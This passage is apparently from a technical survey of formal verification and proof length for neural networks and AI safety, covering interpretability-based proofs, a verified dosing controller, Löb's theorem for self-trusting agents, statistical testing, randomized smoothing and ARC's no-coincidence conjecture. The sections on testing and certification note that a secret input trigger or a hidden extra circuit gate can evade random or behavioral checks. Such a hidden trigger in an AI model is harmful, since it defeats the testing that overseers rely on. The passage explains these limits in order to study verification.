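| every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| pairs of numbers, with the worst case for the rest | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| the same, without using how little some parts vary | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second row relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. One example is the input 5, 17, 40, 9. If the model is right on every sequence that contains 40, ends in 9 and uses at most one other number from this input, then it is also right on this input, because a mixture of 5 and 17 can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone.

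The last two rows differ by one piece of knowledge. Suppose we need the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but there are too many combinations of x, y and z to check. Adding the separate minima of f and g gives a valid lower bound, but it may be too low because y can take a different value in each. If f is 10 at y = 1 and 0 at y = 2, while g is −10 at y = 1 and 0 at y = 2, the sum is always 0, but the separate minima add up to −10. If we know that g hardly depends on z, we can move its average over z into f before minimizing, which gives the correct minimum of 0 in this example. In the models, this doubled the accuracy that a proof of about the same length could establish.

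Across 102 types of proof, those that explained more of the model's behavior tended to be shorter. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that short proofs based on an explanation of a network can also expose errors or gaps in that explanation. Their networks receive two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and must identify the result of combining them. Under their explanation, the networks treat all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements symmetrically, so a single run is enough to check an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. The verifier then bounds the difference between the real network and the idealized one. For any pair where this difference is smaller than the margin by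 which the idealized network favors the right answer, the real network must also be right.

The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair through the network. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, but proved nothing for about half. Many of the networks for which it proved nothing work differently from how the explanation describes. A verifier based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network proved nothing for any of the 100.

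### The error that remains

No explanation matches a trained network exactly. The unexplained part often looks like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst way the noise could combine. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is usually around 0.1, but without information about the signs, the best provable limit on the sum is 1.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. One simple pattern describes the product very well. But when they replaced each matrix with its own main pattern and bounded what remained separately, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful. Multiplying out the matrices gives the actual error but makes the proof longer. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't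 build up.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains its networks in detail but proves only loose bounds on their error. The networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Their ReLU layer approximates the area under a curve, with each of its 512 units contributing one rectangle. Because the curve's slope is never more than 2, a short proof can bound the error for all inputs at once. For the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the proven limit on the relative error is 48% to 70%, depending on the part of the network's calculation, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. The bound is loose because it ignores that rectangles that are too large partly cancel nearby ones that are too small, and Yip and colleagues know no quick way to account for this.

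People wrote all of these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive them automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features for many layers. The error bound for each layer is the previous layer's bound times a constant K, plus any error the layer adds. If K were 2, the first layer's error bound would be multiplied by about a million over the next twenty layers. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

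Training can reduce one source of this error, the interaction between features that affect the same unit. A suitable penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of the total effect on a unit from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed the model's internal values almost as well as before. A larger share makes it safer for a proof to consider only the strongest feature.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, obtained complete proofs at the scale of GPT-2 by rebuilding part of the model. The task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. Somani first replaced components that are hard to verify, such as the usual attention function and layer normalization. This raised the model's average loss from 3.134 to 3.206, so it typically gives the correct next token about 7% less probability.

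Somani then replaced attention heads with short programs that select word pieces by their identity and position. The resulting circuit solves the task with only three connections. A solver proved in 67 seconds that the circuit chooses the right mark for all 1,280 prompts on a fixed list, and that small changes to its final internal values never alter the choice. The proof is short because Somani designed the circuit for it, and the proof doesn't apply to the original model or to other prompts. On a nearly identical task with brackets, extracting a circuit that was always right required all 144 attention heads.

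So far, proofs of this type cover small models or small parts of larger ones. Whether they can extend to a whole language model depends on whether researchers can explain the remaining errors or train models with fewer.

### Proving safety one step at a time

Tools that follow a controller step by step need longer proofs for longer runs, and their errors can grow. Induction avoids this. If every action keeps a safe system safe until the next action, a system that starts safe stays safe forever, so the proof has to cover only one step.

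Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, applied this to a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 ReLUs. Every 12 hours it receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose.

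In their model of the body, the concentration from a single dose D rises to a peak of p · D and then declines. The constant p depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. Let c be the current concentration and L the safe limit. Sirman and colleagues require the network's dose to satisfy

c + p · D ≤ L.

The induction then goes as follows:

1. When the network chooses a dose, c is at most L.
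2. The new dose adds at most p · D. The drug from earlier doses can only decline, because the time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. The total therefore stays at or below c + p · D, which is at most L.
3. The concentration is still at most L when the next dose is due, so the argument starts again from step 1.

For example, if L is 20 milligrams per liter, c is 14, and each 100 milligrams of the drug raises the peak by 1.5, the network may give at most 400 milligrams.

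The condition is linear in the network's input and output, so Marabou can verify it for every combination of inputs in the permitted ranges, such as ages from 18 to 89. Sirman and colleagues proved the induction in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The exponential functions in the model of the body occur only in the Rocq proof, so Marabou does not have to handle them.

Some gaps remain. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, because the software that connects them doesn't yet pass on a certificate. The theorem adds up only the doses the network has given, not any drug already in the blood at the start, although the same induction would cover it. The model of the body is much simpler than a real patient. The guarantee also concerns only overdoses, so a network that never gave vancomycin would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network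 treats infections.

In this case study, the condition can be proved about the network itself because the network is small. For a larger network, a separate component could enforce the condition by capping the dose at (L − c)/p. The proof would then not depend on the network, so its length would be the same for 192 units or a trillion parameters. Control engineers already use filters of this kind, which correct a controller's action whenever it would take the system out of a safe set of states.

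For many machines, nobody can derive a suitable one-step condition by hand. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to learn one. A small neural network assigns a number to every state of the machine. If the number is positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and no step leads from a positive state to one that isn't positive, then the machine never becomes unsafe. Developers train the network on sample states, and a solver checks the conditions for all states. This check is again network verification, as in the cersyve benchmark, and the usual limits on size apply.

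Of these methods, only the filter has a proof whose length doesn't grow with the network. But the filter requires a formula that predicts from a few measurements whether an action is safe. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to extend this approach to general-purpose systems. For a chatbot that advises patients, the formula would have to predict what people do after reading an answer, and no one knows how to write such a formula.

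## Proof length when an agent reasons about its own proofs

The guarantees above cover systems that don't change after verification. An AI system that rewrites its own code or builds a successor would need a new guarantee each time, and it might have to prove that guarantee itself. If the successor also acts on proofs, the guarantee has to cover proofs that nobody has written yet.

Reasoning about proofs in general requires a richer language than propositional logic. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory with axioms for addition and multiplication and the principle of induction. It can express facts about its own proofs because a proof is a string of symbols and any string can be encoded as a number, so checking a proof becomes a calculation. The theories below are all consistent, contain at least basic arithmetic, and have axioms that a program can recognize in polynomial time.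 Length means the number of symbols, except where steps are mentioned.

### How much a stronger theory can save

The sentence "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols" is true, and any proof of it in Peano arithmetic has at least a googolplex symbols, where a googolplex is 10 to the power 10^100. If the sentence were false, it would have a shorter proof. Checking that proof within Peano arithmetic would then prove the sentence false, which would be a contradiction. A proof of the sentence does exist, because a proof in Peano arithmetic can check every shorter string and confirm that none of them proves the sentence.

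Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" turns the argument in the last paragraph into a short proof. A more general result covers a series of theories that starts with Peano arithmetic, then adds variables for sets of numbers, then for sets of such sets, and so on. Even if we consider only sentences that two neighboring theories both prove, no computable function can bound the length of a sentence's shortest proof in the weaker theory given the length of its shortest proof in the stronger one. Gödel stated the general result in 1936, and *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) gives it for this series.

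Gödel stated the theorem for the number of steps in a proof, rather than the number of symbols, and never published a proof of it. Other logicians proved the version for symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of the version for steps in the usual language of arithmetic.

For safety properties of ReLU networks, the saving is at most exponential, because the list of all cases is always a proof.

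### Proving that there is no short contradiction

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. But a theory T can prove weaker statements about itself. Let Con_T(n) be the finite consistency statement "no proof in T of length at most n derives a contradiction". T can prove each of these statements because there are only finitely many strings to check. The statement itself has only about log n symbols when n is written in binary.

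Checking every string would take about 2^n steps. In 1979, Harvey Friedman asked whether T has proofs of Con_T(n) of polynomial length, and proved that they need at least n^ε symbols for some constant ε > 0. Buss outlines the argument:

1. Let φ be a sentence which states that φ itself has no T-proof of length at most n^δ, for a small constant δ.
2. If φ were false, it would have such a proof. T could verify that proof and thereby prove "not φ". If δ is small enough, all of this fits into n symbols, so T would have a contradiction of length at most n.
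3. T can carry out step 2 itself, so it has a short proof that Con_T(n) implies φ.
4. A very short proof of Con_T(n) would therefore give a proof of φ of length at most n^δ. But φ is true, so no such proof exists.

Pavel Pudlák later answered Friedman's question by showing that polynomial length is enough for many theories, including Peano arithmetic and standard set theory. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, explains that the proof defines truth only for sentences of limited complexity. A theory can't define truth for all of its own sentences, but a proof with n symbols contains no sentence longer than n symbols. T can therefore show that every line of an n-symbol proof is true, so no line is a contradiction.

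For theories with finitely many axioms and a suitable set of rules, Pudlák narrowed the range of proof lengths to between n/log² n and n, up to constant factors. If these constants were 1, a proof that there is no contradiction of up to a million symbols would be between about 2,500 and a million symbols long. Checking every binary string a million symbols long would instead mean checking 2^1,000,000 strings.

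A theory that proves T consistent can prove Con_T(n) in about log n symbols by substituting n into the general statement. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that Gödel's second theorem follows from this and Friedman's lower bound. If T proved its own consistency, it could prove Con_T(n) in about log n symbols, which is fewer than Friedman's bound allows.

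### Certifying a successor that uses a stronger theory

Suppose an agent accepts only proofs in a theory S, and its successor will use a theory T. The agent wants to know that any safety property the successor proves will be true. For ReLU networks, it is enough for the agent to prove Con_T(n), the statement that no T-proof of length n or less derives a contradiction, for a large enough n. If the successor proved a false property, some input would violate it, and running the network on that input would give a fairly short T-proof that the property is false. Together, the two proofs would give a contradiction in T. So once the agent has proved Con_T(n), it can rely on all of the successor's safety proofs up to a length somewhat smaller than n.

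Joosten (2020) remarks in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* that if T is much stronger than S, it is hard to see how S could prove Con_T(n) except by listing all the candidate proofs. Pudlák and Jan Krajíček conjectured that for every theory S, there is a theory T for which the S-proofs of Con_T(n) are longer than any polynomial in n. They proved that this conjecture is equivalent to the claim that propositional logic has no optimal proof system. A proof system P is optimal if, for every other system Q, the shortest P-proof of each tautology is at most polynomially longer than the shortest Q-proof.

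One half of their proof starts from a theory S that does have polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) for every T, and builds an optimal proof system from it. A proof of a formula F in the new system is any S-proof of the sentence "F is a tautology". To show that this system is optimal, Joosten compares it with an arbitrary system Q:

1. Let T be basic arithmetic plus the axiom "Q proves only tautologies". If F has a short Q-proof, T has a short proof that F is a tautology, and S can verify that T has one.
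2. If F were not a tautology, some assignment would make it false. T could check that assignment, so it would also have a short proof that F is not a tautology.
3. T would then have a short contradiction. S has a short proof that this doesn't happen, so S has a short proof that F is a tautology.

For the other half, let P be an optimal proof system and let S be basic arithmetic plus the axiom "P proves only tautologies". For any T, we can write Con_T(n) as a propositional formula whose variables encode the supposed contradiction. Some proof system has short proofs of these formulas, since a system can adopt them as axioms. Because P is optimal, it must also have fairly short proofs of them, which S can turn into proofs of Con_T(n).

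The first half also limits what an agent can gain from a successor. If S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n), then S can prove everything of this kind that T proves, with proofs that are only polynomially longer. So a successor that the agent can certify with polynomial-length proofs shortens proofs of safety properties by at most a polynomial. If the conjecture is true, then for any theory the agent uses, a stronger one has far shorter proofs of some safety properties, but the agent has no polynomial-length proofs to certify a successor that uses it.

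| Theory the successor uses | Length of the agent's proof that it has no contradiction within n symbols |
|---|---|
| one that the agent can prove consistent | about log n |
| the agent's own theory, if it is of a suitable kind | at least n^ε, at most polynomial in n |
| some stronger theories | more than polynomial, if no optimal proof system exists |

Nobody has proved the third row without assuming a conjecture, and doing so would be at least as hard as proving NP ≠ coNP. If NP = coNP, some proof system has short proofs of all tautologies, so that system is optimal. Nobody knows whether an optimal system could exist if NP ≠ coNP.

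The conjecture also leaves open how much stronger T has to be. Pudlák considers it plausible that T only has to prove S consistent. Not every new axiom makes S strong enough, because Pavel Hrubeš found true sentences that S can't prove, but when they are added to S as axioms, S still has polynomial-length proofs of the larger theory's finite consistency.

### Löb's theorem and trust in one's own proofs

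An agent might want a single proof that covers its successors' proofs of every length. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for self-modifying agents that act only after proving that the action meets their goals. Suppose such an agent wants to build a successor that uses the same theory T and follows the same rule. It can't foresee every action the successor will take, so it has to argue in general that the successor will act only if T proves that the action is safe, and that whatever T proves is true.

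T can't prove the second part of this argument. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves p, then p" only when it also proves p itself. When p is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle.

An agent that uses T plus the axiom "T is consistent" can rely on the safety proofs of a successor that uses T. But that successor would in turn need its own successor to use a still weaker theory. The online essay *escaping the loebian obstacle* argues that anyone who reasons in a logic must already believe that the logic is sound, and can extend this belief to other agents' proofs. One objection, raised in a reply to the essay, is that writing the belief down creates a new system, which can prove that the old logic is sound but still can't prove its own soundness.

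Limiting the length of proofs lets the agent avoid this obstacle, but it then needs a consistency proof whose length depends on the limit. For a fixed n, the agent can prove Con_T(n) in length polynomial in n and rely on the successor's safety proofs up to about length n. The same consistency proof covers every later copy that uses T and keeps to the limit. By Friedman's lower bound, a higher limit eventually requires a longer consistency proof, and no finite proof of this kind covers all lengths.

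There may also be ways to avoid the obstacle altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Agents that maximize expected utility don't need a proof before they act, and the paper sketches conditions under which they keep their properties over time.

### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

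*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can only search for proofs up to some length. The main example is a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma once against another program whose code it can read. The players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

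When two FairBots meet, each seems to wait for the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all gave a wrong answer or a wrong argument at first. In fact, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. The proof is easiest to follow if we assume that verifying a proof of m symbols takes at most c · m symbols for some constant c, which Critch considers reasonable for well-designed systems:

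1. Let ψ(k) be the sentence "If ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k symbols, then the two FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose that ψ(k) has such a proof. Verifying it takes at most c√k symbols. Together, ψ(k) and the fact that it has a short proof imply that the FairBots cooperate. The combined proof has about √k + c√k symbols, plus a multiple of log k for writing the number k. For large k, this is less than k.
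3. The FairBots would therefore find a proof that they cooperate, and so they would cooperate. This is exactly what ψ(k) claims, so we have proved ψ(k) for all large k.
4. The proof in steps 1 to 3 has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols. For large k, ψ(k) thus has a proof of at most √k symbols, and it follows that the FairBots cooperate.

The general theorem replaces the limit k with a function f(k) and the statement about FairBots with any statement p(k). Suppose T proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then T proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. f(k) must be large enough for a proof of that length to contain the number k and a verification of another proof that mentions k. If verification takes a constant multiple of a proof's length, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

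A length limit therefore doesn't restore general self-trust for self-modifying agents. If one proof established that T's proofs of p(k) are reliable up to length f(k) for every k, T could already prove p(k) for all large k. The polynomial-length certificates above avoid this problem because each covers only one length limit.

The theorem implies that the FairBots cooperate with each other even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. An opponent that defects can't exploit them. But the theorem doesn't specify how large k has to be, and it measures a proof by its number of symbols, not the time needed to find it.

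### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Some recent papers apply incompleteness arguments to AI safety. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) represents a single interaction with an AI system as a string x containing the input, the output and a policy. P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy. A verifier is a theory T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so a repetitive string typically has lower complexity than a random one of the same length.

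Hasan proves that for all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If it did, a program could search T's proofs for such a statement and print x. The program's length would be a fixed number of symbols plus about log n symbols to write n. For large n, this is less than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a theory can't prove "K(x) > n" for large n, so it also can't prove that statement together with any other claim. A verifier only has to prove P(x), that x complies with the policy, and it can do that without proving how complex x is. The theorem therefore doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity.

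For example, suppose the policy requires a car's chosen speed to be at most 50. The input might be a camera image with a million random bits, which makes K(x) very large. But for every compliant interaction, the verifier only has to read the chosen speed and compare it with 50. Hasan also assumes that a large share of all possible strings comply with the policy, which can easily be true here.

The theorem therefore limits what T can prove about complexity. It gives no lower bound on the length of safety proofs and doesn't show that some safe behavior has no proof. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which is possible only because P(x) can often be proved for individual interactions.

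### Safe and trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can meet all three of the following definitions:

- A system is safe if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has a nonzero chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

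The simplest example assumes that the system A is deterministic and always gives an answer. It uses a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program always halts, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. A safe system can't answer that the program always halts, because that would be wrong, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this in a few lines, but A can't give that answer.

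This result limits what A can output. The fact itself still has a short proof, which is available to people who trust A, and another AI system that assumes A is safe could give the same proof. Adding "A is safe" to A's own axioms doesn't help, because the new system is vulnerable to a new program that runs the new system instead of A. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge this and don't claim that human reasoning is superior. The same trick would work on a human whose answer the program could look up.

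The definition of safety also differs from what most people mean by a safe AI system. A system that always answers "don't know" is safe in this sense, and this is trivial to prove. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out proofs that an AI system is safe.

Panigrahy and Sharan's version with a time limit is closer to a result about proof length. For any number of steps t, they construct a program that halts if A answers that it won't halt within t steps, and otherwise runs forever. If A gave that answer in fewer than t − c steps, for a small constant c, the program would halt within t steps and A would be wrong. A safe system must therefore run for almost t steps or answer "don't know". People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program doesn't halt within t steps, however large t is.

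The gap resembles the one in Friedman's theorem, where a statement has only long proofs in T but is easy to prove once we assume T is consistent. But Panigrahy and Sharan's bound concerns the running time of one system on a program designed to contradict that system's answer. A ReLU network being verified doesn't normally contain a copy of its verifier, so we can't infer from the bound how long its safety proof has to be.

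## Guarantees that ask for less than a complete proof

A proof of a safety property covers every allowed input with certainty. Guarantees that allow some failures, or a small chance of being wrong, can be much easier to establish, and some don't depend on proof length.

### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet, and someone tests it on N inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all N pass with probability

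(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−pN).

The right side falls to 5% when pN reaches ln 20, which is about 3. So if the failure rate were above 3/N, a run without failures would have a probability below 5%. After such a run, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/N. For example, if a system passes all of 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03%.

The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, because the argument uses only the test results. But it grows as the target failure rate shrinks. Showing that fewer than one input in a billion causes a failure takes 3 billion tests with no failures, and a system that passes could still fail about once a day if it answers a billion questions a day.

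The limit also applies only to inputs that resemble the tests. Suppose a network misbehaves only when its input contains a certain 20-digit code. A random code matches with probability 10^(−20), so random testing will almost never find the failure, but anyone who knows the code can trigger it every time. The tests must also be fresh. If developers fix the failures they find and rerun the same tests, a clean result no longer supports the limit.

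### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can give guarantees against deliberate changes to an input if the developers first modify the classifier. Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image x, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every color value and returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy image.

Suppose f gives one label to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that g then gives this label to every image within a distance of

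R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the color values.

In the worst case, f switches to another label at a flat boundary, and an attacker moves the image straight toward it. If the boundary is at distance R from x, a noisy copy of x stays on the correct side with probability Φ(R/σ) = p. After a move of length r, this probability is Φ((R − r)/σ), which is above 1/2 when r < R.

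For example, suppose color values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and f gives the same label to all 10,000 noisy copies of an image. By the 3/N rule, p is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.9997) is 3.43, so R is about 0.86. For an image with 3,072 color values, this radius covers every change of up to 0.86/√3072 = 0.0155 per value, or almost 4 of 255 brightness levels. For the 150,528 inputs of VGG16, the same radius covers only about half a level per value. Using 100,000 copies raises R only to 1.00. A larger σ can raise R more, but f then has to recognize noisier images.

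The guarantee applies only to g, so developers have to deploy g, which runs f many times for each answer. Each guarantee covers one image and has a small chance of being wrong. Encoding a hard formula in f doesn't make g hard to certify in this way, because a violation near a few isolated inputs has little effect on the most likely label.

### Certification from labeled examples

Well-chosen tests might prove more than random ones if we already know something about the system's structure. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, ask how many labeled examples it takes to prove that a system computes exactly the intended function. They assume the system belongs to a known class, such as circuits with at most s gates. A set of examples is a certificate if every member of the class that is correct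 on all of them is also correct on every other input.

One of their examples is the function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its n inputs is 1 or all of them are. A circuit with two threshold gates can compute it, where a threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. Among circuits with at most two such gates, n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 examples are enough to identify the function, which is 5,152 for n = 100. If the circuit might have three gates, the certificate needs all 2^100 inputs, or about 10^30. The reason is simple:

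1. Choose any pattern of n zeros and ones. One gate can detect it by adding the inputs that should be 1, subtracting those that should be 0, and checking whether the result reaches the number of ones in the pattern.
2. Connect this gate to the output gate with a weight large enough to override everything else. The new circuit gives the wrong answer for the chosen pattern and the right answer for every other input.
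3. There is one such circuit for each of the 2^n patterns, and each example exposes only one of them.

The same argument works for every function that threshold circuits with at least two layers can compute. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis proved a similar result for a simplified type of transformer, where one more attention head and six more numbers in each position's internal state are enough. These bounds apply only to evidence from behavior, and someone who can inspect the circuit may notice the extra gate.

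Allowing a limited number of mistakes barely shortens the certificate. With 100 input bits and up to a million permitted mistakes, it still needs at least 2^79 examples, or about 6 × 10^23. Bounding the error rate takes far fewer examples. A polynomial number can show that the system is wrong on at most 0.1% of all inputs, but with 2^100 possible inputs, that still allows more than 10^27 mistakes.

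Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers to decide whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. For each number length, they kept 150 models that had passed two checks without an error, with up to 20,000 pairs of numbers in each check. For each pair, the models had to accept the correct sum and reject every version with one wrong bit. They then tested the models on new pairs.

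| Bits per number | Test examples | Models with errors | Median errors among those models | Fewest examples that expose all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 40 |

We should expect some errors under the 3/N rule. Each check on 10-bit numbers used 240,000 examples, which supports a failure rate of at most about 1 in 80,000 if we treat the examples as independent. A model failing at that rate would make about 39 errors on the test set, and the worst model made 29.

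The ten faulty 10-bit models made their errors on entirely different examples. Ten examples can expose them all, but choosing those examples requires knowing where the errors are. Random testing needs 3,010,601 examples, almost 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten models. Testing only correct sums and errors in the three highest bits makes the search easier, but it misses one of the 12-bit models. These results leave open whether training favors functions that are easier to certify than the worst cases in the theorems.

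### Estimates that presume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate failure rates from a network's weights instead of from its behavior on samples. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes the basic principle of treating two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are related. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes an estimator that first treats all parts of a calculation as independent, then corrects its estimate as dependencies are identified.

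The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about 3 million runs in total, whereas waiting for a catastrophe in random tests takes about 10^18.

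If someone then shows that the first two conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to 10^(−12). But if all three always occur together and nobody notices, the true probability is a trillion times the original estimate. A heuristic argument therefore supports a best guess given the known dependencies, but does not bound its error.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to fully connected networks with random weights. The method starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the units' average values and how those values vary together, without running any inputs through the network. More precise versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

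Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that this takes about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error in networks with a fixed number of layers and n units per layer. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, the squared error of the best versions was about 1/1,000 of sampling's when the networks had two hidden layers, and 1/10 to 1/100 when they had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

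The new method's advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. If an event has probability p, an estimate from N samples has an average squared error of about p/N, while guessing zero has a squared error of p². Sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero when p is below 1/N. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the new method had a relative error below 30% even for probabilities near two in a million.

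These results hold on average over random weights, so they guarantee nothing about any particular trained network. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd started a competition to improve the estimates for random networks. In their announcement, they call methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Training creates dependencies, so presuming independence will often give the wrong answer for a trained network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s approach works only if a short argument can correct that answer. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

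A reversible circuit on 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros. If a random circuit behaves like a random function, each of them produces an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), so we would expect about 2^n exceptions to P. The probability that there are no exceptions is about e^(−2^n), or 10^(−445) for n = 10.

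The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time checking program that accepts at least one polynomial-length argument for each circuit with property P, but accepts no argument for 99% of random circuits.

Verifying P is at least as hard as proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. Given a formula with n variables, we can build a circuit that reads three blocks of n bits. It leaves the third block unchanged if the first block satisfies the formula, and otherwise flips every bit of the third. An input that ends in n zeros then keeps them only if its first block satisfies the formula, so the circuit has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If the checking program never accepted a circuit without property P, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP.

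The conjecture avoids this consequence by letting the program wrongly accept some circuits that violate P. For example, some circuits leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n without any visible pattern. For these circuits, P depends on only 2^n cases, each of which violates it with probability 2^(−n), so P holds for about 1/e, or 37%, of them. The program must accept an argument for every circuit that satisfies P. If the only available argument is that the first n bits don't change, the program will also accept the 63% that violate P.

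In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They showed that wide random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the activation function averages to zero over normally distributed values. Tanh meets this condition, and so does a ReLU shifted downward, but an ordinary ReLU makes the outputs more alike with each layer. They don't predict whether the conjecture is true, but its truth would be evidence that rare behavior leaves a detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and AI models probably contain some.

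Even if short arguments exist, they may be hard to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behavior. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to get around this by recording a network's structure as training creates it, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, doubts that this can work. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, points out that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occurred together in its training data, and an explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But an explanation that also includes "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact is useless for safety, and Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which brute facts to allow.

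In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC now takes only facts about the data as given and tries to explain everything the network computes from them. ARC wants its methods to predict how much losing the queen lowers a chess model's chance of winning, more accurately than playing out a set of games would. It is still far from that goal. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case of turning structure into better estimates.

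### Proofs by conversation

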